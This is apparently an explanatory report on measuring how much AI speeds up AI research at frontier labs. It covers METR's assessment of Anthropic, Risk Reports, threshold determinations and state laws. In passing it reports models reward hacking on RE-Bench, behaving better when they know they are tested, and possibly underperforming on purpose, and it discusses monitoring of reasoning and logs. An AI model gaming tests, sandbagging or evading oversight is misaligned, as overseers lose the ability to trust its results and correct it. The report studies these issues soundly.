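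Test tasks are also much cheaper to run than a company's main training run. RE-Bench tasks need at most eight high-end graphics processors, so an agent can try many solutions and keep the best. When OpenAI gave its first MLE-bench agent eight tries at each contest instead of one, the share of contests in which it won at least one medal rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. A company can't afford to repeat its main training run this way, so it has to rely on predictions from small experiments. RE-Bench includes one small task that tests such predictions.

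These omissions mostly make the tests poor evidence for full automation. They matter less for a company whose staff choose the projects and check the results, because an agent can speed up that company's work without doing either task well. High scores are therefore better evidence that an agent can usefully help researchers than that it can replace them.

### How a score can be too high or too low

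A model can score below its ability if testers haven't found the instructions, tools and software that let it perform well. Finding them is called elicitation. In PaperBench, software that stopped agents from finishing early raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. This reversed their ranking, so testing with only one setup could have identified the wrong model as the better researcher.

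Outside tests may underestimate what a model can do inside the company that developed it, because the developer can spend months improving the tools around the model. METR tries different setups on a small set of practice tasks before its main test, but it often has little time before a release. It had only ten working days of access for the tasks it ran on Claude Opus 5.5.

Reward hacking, which means earning points in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, can make a score too high. On the RE-Bench task described earlier, an agent might copy the finished model instead of making the training script faster. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench attempts but in fewer than 1% of its HCAST attempts. One likely reason is that agents can see more of the scoring code in RE-Bench.

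METR uses AI systems, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, and changes the scores when it finds some. If METR misses a case, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. But counting every detected case as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. A high rate of cheating also limits how useful the model would be, since researchers would have to check its results.

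Models are also typically aware when someone is testing them, and METR reports that they behave better as a result. A model might therefore cheat less in a test than at work. It could also perform badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions, which would make its research ability look lower than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. The review found many cases of cheating but led METR to conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model made METR more confident in its results. Such a review is useful only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and METR expected the approach to need considerable work to stay effective as models improved.

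## How is the speed-up inside a company measured?

Companies and outside evaluators ask staff how much AI helps them, count what staff and AI agents do, and check whether new models are improving faster than earlier ones did. The last method comes closest to what Anthropic's acceleration test describes. METR used it at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of error.

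### Why attention moved away from tests

Once models were scoring near the maximum on the tests, the results could no longer offer reassurance that the models' abilities were limited. But high scores don't show how much a model speeds up a company's research, because that also depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and what else slows them down. Two companies with the same model could see quite different speed-ups if only one had enough computing power to run extra experiments.

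In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In May, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic publish other kinds of evidence, including some that would reveal a change earlier.

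### Staff surveys

Anthropic's staff have reported steeply rising uplift from AI. The forum user wunan cites a system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. In April 2026, staff put the figure at about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, informal polls on the company's Slack averaged about 12x for its most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted in those polls with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

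These figures don't form a reliable trend, because Anthropic asked different groups in different ways. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The wording of a survey question can change the answer a great deal. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked. The speed-up usually overstates the gain in value. Someone might make ten charts in the time one used to take, for example, but most of the extra charts may not be worth much.

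Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent, and METR found only 3% of respondents anomalous enough to remove. The answers could still all be too high, and METR doubted such large increases partly because its own staff gave lower estimates.

Even an accurate survey measures the effect on individuals, which can differ from the effect on the company. If everyone codes four times faster but still waits for the same computing cluster, most staff could truthfully report a large gain while the company's models improved only slightly faster.

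### What happened when METR timed developers

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 is the best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and collected 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, then compared completion times.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38–39%, according to METR's summary on the site of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

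They thought a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in April 2026, their estimated 4x speed-up would really be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to newer tools, other kinds of work or people who use AI all day.

The slowdown result is out of date. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that more recent tools do speed developers up. But it could no longer measure the gain well, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. In METR's follow-up trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason.

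Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. The trial probably also missed the most active AI users. METR (2026) therefore considered its new estimate a likely lower bound and warned that these problems would get worse as AI improved. They would also be worse for a frontier developer that tried the same experiment on its own researchers, and the developer would have to slow down its own work to run it.

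### Code, spending and agent hours

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly measure activity. Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to pad code. Kwa's analysis of the same figure, described earlier, gives an uplift of about 2.5x.

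OpenAI published a broader set of figures on 6 September 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. OpenAI adds up the hours of all agents running at once, including those that other agents start. The figure of 3.1 therefore means 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

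Agent time could overstate or understate agents' contribution because it measures hours worked rather than output. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for two hours and keeps one fix, that counts as a full agent-workday, whether a colleague would have needed ten minutes or a week to find the fix. Time spent on dead ends counts too. But agents can also get through more in an hour than a person can.

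If each agent-workday were worth one researcher's workday, research labour would be 4.1 times what people supply alone, which would make overall progress about 1.5x faster under the formula explained earlier. OpenAI makes no such estimate. It expects progress to speed up less than its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain limited.

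OpenAI also reports what its agents' work would cost at the prices it charges customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day and the top tenth used more than $7,000. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median at around $150 in June and early July, before it climbed steeply. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise could reflect a different price per token rather than more work.

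The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a new high in August 2026, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then than in January 2025, when its records began. Its figures can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the extra chips.

OpenAI comes closer to measuring output by tracking how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the results, and success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which would make the rates look too high if those sessions tended to be failures. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

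Some of the better evidence in the post is that researchers posted less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI found no sign that they had taken their questions to another human-run channel. Several teams also saw fewer people at the sessions they held to help with experiments, and one team cancelled its sessions. Agents seem to have taken over helping researchers with work that used to slow them down, but these changes don't show how much faster the research went.

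A fall in activity figures can also mislead. In August, new security rules restricted where Astra could run, and the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Tracking only the most advanced models would therefore have shown a large drop even though the total barely changed.

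OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set and defined the goal, took the measurements and published the result. The figures are still informative, but no outsider has confirmed them.

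### How a capability index shows a change of pace

A capability index measures the result of research, so nobody has to guess what an hour of agent time is worth. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Both versions rely on item response theory, a method from exam design that gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

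1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests.

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards. Few benchmarks link the internal results to Epoch's public data, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

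To look for an acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one straight line to the models before a chosen point and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the later slope in METR's chart of Anthropic's models as 29 points a year, and METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15. At the later rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

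METR dates each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it. This puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and keeps a delayed launch from looking like slow research.

The ratio depends on which models the analyst includes and where the first line ends. With only a few models after the break, a single large jump can look like a lasting change of slope. The scale is also uncertain, because it depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, and different assumptions stretch or compress different parts of it. Nobody can check directly whether a rise from 150 to 155 is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 135.

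### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

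METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate is narrower, because it covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

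The table compares METR's estimates from the index with other readings of similar data.

| Analysis | Later slope compared with earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| An earlier system card estimate, before Anthropic's newest internal models | about 1.7x |
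| dprkay's chart with a sudden jump as well as a new slope | 1.63x |

The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out that progress has barely sped up.

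The figure is lower, at 1.4x, when models from all developers are included, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparisons across companies misleading. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

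The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change rather than a single jump, because the newer internal models kept improving at the faster rate. With public models alone, Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's expectations also don't seem to have biased the result, since Mowshowitz notes that its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration.

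### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

In the public part of its reasoning, METR first rules out extra training compute as the cause of the change, because it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. The remaining explanation is better algorithms and data, which could come from AI's help, a larger staff or new ideas that people had without AI.

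METR's interviews gave some evidence about these causes. One researcher, whose account Brinsa reports, said that coding a single idea could take one or two days, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring and a third whose favoured explanation Anthropic replaced with "[redacted non-AI factor]". Staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

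METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. AI still contributes mainly by helping people. It can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

If one set of causes started the acceleration and another now sustains it, a single straight line since October 2025 is slightly odd. The first causes could have faded as AI's help grew, or progress could have sped up again during 2026. dprkay favours the second explanation and suspects that the pace was about 1.5x for much of the year and reached 2x only recently. The index includes too few models to show which is right. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might, but Anthropic redacted them.

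### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

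METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing all the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. If the details would speed up rivals, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was investigating. That would be a reason to show them privately to a government or a second evaluator, who could check METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz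 praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should see the full report, and supports a call to subpoena the company.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That gives it some reason to be gentle, though in this case it made its complaint publicly.

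### Could something else explain the change?

The most developed alternative explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from an older advance. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist asks why the second shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale training of reasoning models, arriving later at Anthropic.

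Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in several measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, but warned that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. The argument also fits METR's view that something other than AI's help mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of October 2026, because a one-time change in training methods would mean AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration.

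dprkay's charts raise a different possibility. Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than the models before it that dprkay prefers to fit a sudden jump at its arrival and a new slope afterwards. The new slope is then 1.63x the old one, or 1.69x if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model's help to show up in later ones. On these versions, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

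dprkay also warns that the whole pattern could be noise, given how uncertain each model's score is. And because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, the index might tend to produce straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like.

Later models should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic is seeing a delayed gain from reasoning models, its index should keep rising at about the present rate, then slow as that gain runs out. If AI's help is growing and nothing else holds research back, the index should rise faster. Outsiders can check this only if Anthropic keeps publishing scores for the models it uses internally, because public models appear later and leave out some of the evidence.

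## Has any company crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any existing model had met the threshold. Nine months earlier, the company had called the risk very low.

### February to July: "very low" and "on trend"

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's older, lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had noted the same problem with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised at that model's launch to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable successor, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold.

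In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR accepted this conclusion but not the argument for it, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. Besides its complaints about the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This omission was serious because Anthropic later declared the acceleration part of the threshold met.

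METR based its agreement on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. But an absence of reports is reassuring only once a model has been public for months, so it can't help a company decide whether to use a new model in its own research.

When Anthropic announced a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, its capability index had begun to rise faster. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports that the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysis placed the change. Most of that range is above the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires. The company still concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than ever, because it credited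 the faster progress to human research rather than AI. That conclusion depended on the cause of the acceleration, which is much harder to measure than the acceleration itself.

In June, Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and "on the expected trendline of improvement". METR also found the model roughly on trend, based partly on evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, described the model's effect on the company's research as "in line with current trends".

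A model well below human researchers clearly fails the replacement test, but comparing a model with the trend is a poor way to apply the acceleration test. If the trend has become twice as steep, a model that falls on it is evidence that the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic could have kept rating its models as on trend long after the trend had become steep enough to cross the threshold.

### The public and private versions of the August report

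Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as low. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is wrote that the company held this view with "noticeably less conviction" than before.

In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

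METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. If effective compute used to grow 9x a year, that acceleration would raise growth to about 76x a year, compared with 81x for a full doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the speed-up roughly twofold.

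The public wording was compatible with a best estimate just below two, but it hid how close the decision was. Someone who read only the public report would have thought that Anthropic was below its threshold, when its staff knew that it might already be above it.

In its November review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because METR describes the threshold as an "early warning", which should come before the danger does. METR also didn't think a crossing by July was likely. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't happened by then.

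The Risk Reports still gave outsiders a lot of information they wouldn't otherwise have had. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt their value and credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. His praise assumes that the company didn't quietly leave out the worst facts.

### Had progress doubled by October?

The published estimates rose quickly in the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in a later card for a smaller Haiku model. METR's estimate on 5 November was about 1.9x. Part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so progress did not necessarily speed up by that much between the two documents.

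Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. But METR's central figures would still put Anthropic short of one of its two baselines.

That baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help, which is 1.2 times the old pace by METR's figures. To double the baseline, Anthropic would have needed to reach 2.4 times the old pace, and METR's central estimate was about 2 times.

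These figures are rough, and if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubling would meet the test. The calculation therefore can't settle whether Anthropic had met it by October, but it shows how someone could accept that progress had doubled and still think Anthropic hadn't met the test.

### Three filings in 15 days

Anthropic disclosed its determination in the paperwork for its first public sale of shares. Companies planning such a sale in the United States must file a registration statement that warns investors of the main risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared how the three versions treat automated research.

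In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted its earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold, though the rest of the passage suggests that this was still true.

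Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data. Because it also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, outsiders can't check the main basis for the determination. Benjamin Todd, an outsider whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much research its AI systems do. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic's own forecast could be very different.

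Publishing the determination in a stock-market filing does not guarantee that it is right. The cover of the first amendment to the registration statement carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Anthropic has a strong reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement. But the law is meant to protect people who buy the shares, and they may see faster progress as good news as well as a risk.

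### Why Anthropic didn't count Mythos 5.2

One day before the determination, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. These statements are compatible with the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research and not a single model.

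*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects Anthropic's decision on this model, citing METR's finding, published days earlier, of a 1.9x acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts the other main risk ratings in the card, at least tentatively, but thinks they all ultimately depend on "vibes". In his view, Anthropic collects a great deal of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decides by feel whether that is enough.

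This criticism is persuasive for the acceleration test, which doesn't suit single models. A new model comes from research done with the help of earlier models, and its own effect on the pace of research appears only in its successors. When Anthropic writes a system card, it therefore can't yet observe how much the new model will accelerate progress, and it can nearly always conclude that the model hasn't accelerated it yet. The filing avoids this problem because Anthropic considered the overall pace of progress and what it expected next.

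The outside opinion in the card, from METR, didn't help much with this question either. METR had prepared it by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release and before finishing its larger assessment. It refers readers to that later assessment for its broader understanding. In the earlier opinion, METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but it wasn't certain. That supports Anthropic's view on replacement, but a model can double the pace of research without fully automating it.

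Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These results are impressive and make a large acceleration of research easier to believe. But they are mostly on work with a clear goal, so they are little evidence that the model could choose a laboratory's research projects.

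### What has Anthropic done since?

The policy mainly requires Anthropic to work towards its own published safety goals. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pursue the relevant parts of the Frontier Safety Roadmap once the company reaches the threshold. Anthropic had already started some of those projects, such as its research on extreme security, so the determination changed little about them. The company wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

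The filing does explain why one of these projects, Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI, is urgent. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people might struggle to understand or control them. The plan is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the models can monitor the logs.

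Some of Anthropic's other duties are harder to apply to a determination based on forecasts. The policy can require an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If no current model has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet, even though it has declared the threshold met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review. According to Anthropic's policy page, the Trust has had that power since April, along with the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

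This argument is weaker against the promises to delay development, because they also cover a company that will soon have a model above the threshold. But they apply only if Anthropic can tell that it is well ahead or that all its close competitors are careful. Either would be hard to show when several companies are close together and there is little public information about their safeguards.

Unless one of those conditions held, the policy didn't require Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model or its pause in releasing new ones. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and will be the first since the determination. The company will then have to explain which models it counts as having crossed the threshold, or why none has.

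Anthropic has argued that its old rules discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. Under the new rules it made such a declaration within nine months, while the evidence from existing models was still disputed. This fits its view that companies will be more honest about danger if honesty has fewer consequences for them. But the company has also passed its most important threshold for AI research with few binding consequences, as critics of the new rules feared.

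### Where do OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand?

OpenAI's own figures suggest its models have passed the lower of its two self-improvement thresholds and are well short of the higher one. Comparing figures with thresholds can't replace an official rating, however. In September, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which it rates separately from self-improvement.

The High threshold requires help equivalent to giving every researcher an engineer assistant. OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for each human workday, which would meet that standard on average if an agent's day were worth about a third of an engineer's. The main doubt is whether every researcher gets that much help. A minority of heavy users run up far higher costs than the median researcher, so the typical researcher gets less help than the average.

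OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further off. Even if a day of agent time were worth a day of a researcher's time, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times faster, far short of the five times in OpenAI's speed test. A superhuman researcher should also do far better than OpenAI's agents did on the company's own research tasks, and far better than public models did when Kinniment and colleagues asked them to design evaluations.

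Google DeepMind's position is harder to judge from outside. Its acceleration level depends on how much a model has already sped up AI progress, and Google holds most of the evidence about its own work. When it assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October, it looked for "significant end-to-end acceleration". On a natural reading, a model that halved the time engineers spend on code wouldn't qualify if the whole process, from an idea to a finished model, took as long as before. Google would need records of the whole process to tell whether a model qualified, and its framework doesn't commit it to publishing them.

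The closest thing to an outside check on either company is METR's version of the capability index, which covers models from all developers and shows progress at about 1.4 times its earlier rate. That is well below a doubling and even further below OpenAI's fivefold pace. But the index combines models from several companies, including Anthropic, so one company could be moving much faster than the average. METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", which means it had not examined OpenAI or Google in the same depth.

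### Who can check the company's judgement?

Anthropic decided what counted as AI's contribution, which forecasts to trust and when the evidence was strong enough. METR has examined these decisions more closely than any other outside organisation, and each time Anthropic limited what METR could see or publish.

METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the internal version. METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research.

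| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly data and answers from Anthropic, plus ten working days with the model | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal Risk Report only | Redact the review or veto its publication |
| Review of automated research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

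Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start. The November terms were better because readers at least learned that evidence was missing and whether the findings depended on it.

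Anthropic also asked Claude to review the company's assessment of misalignment risk, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The review could catch errors in the reasoning with little effort, but it can't count as an independent check because the assessment is partly about whether Claude itself can be trusted.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic applied its threshold in good faith. It let METR see figures that contradicted the tone of its public report, and it declared the threshold met based on forecasts, without waiting for a model that clearly qualified. But METR could correct the public account only because Anthropic had chosen to share its private one. Without that access, probably no one would have challenged the August statement that the speed-up was below twofold.

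The correction also came late. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously would have in more than seven months.

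## Should governments list it as a separate risk?

Governments have a good case for making companies assess and report automated AI research as a separate risk. The case for a legal limit is weaker, because there is no agreed way to tell when a company has reached one. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law names automated AI research as a risk.

### What the California and New York laws cover

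*California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must assess "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

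New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Sabotage by a misaligned model could fall under evading control if a single incident did enough damage. Both states also require large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which partly addresses the risk of theft. But faster research under human direction doesn't fit any of the three kinds of incident. The developer in the earlier example, which doubled its research pace while people stayed in charge, could comply without treating the change as a risk.

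A regulator could try to read the definition more broadly. It covers the development and use of models, so a company that used one model to build a second might share responsibility for an attack that the second made possible. The company could answer that it already assesses the second model for that danger. Neither the regulator nor the company would be addressing the pace of progress.

Both laws do cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they review risk before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the danger that the model will get around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company in California can choose a different reasonable schedule, but New York must agree to any change. The summaries are confidential, though New York's regulators can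 share them with other government bodies.

The two states will therefore learn something about unreleased models. However, the summaries need only cover catastrophic risk as the laws define it, so a company could leave out how much AI had sped up its research.

Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish under these laws. In New York, breaking this rule can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that put a threshold for AI research in one of these frameworks might therefore have to honour it. But the laws require a framework only for catastrophic risks, so a company can keep its other thresholds in a voluntary document, as OpenAI does with its levels for self-improvement.

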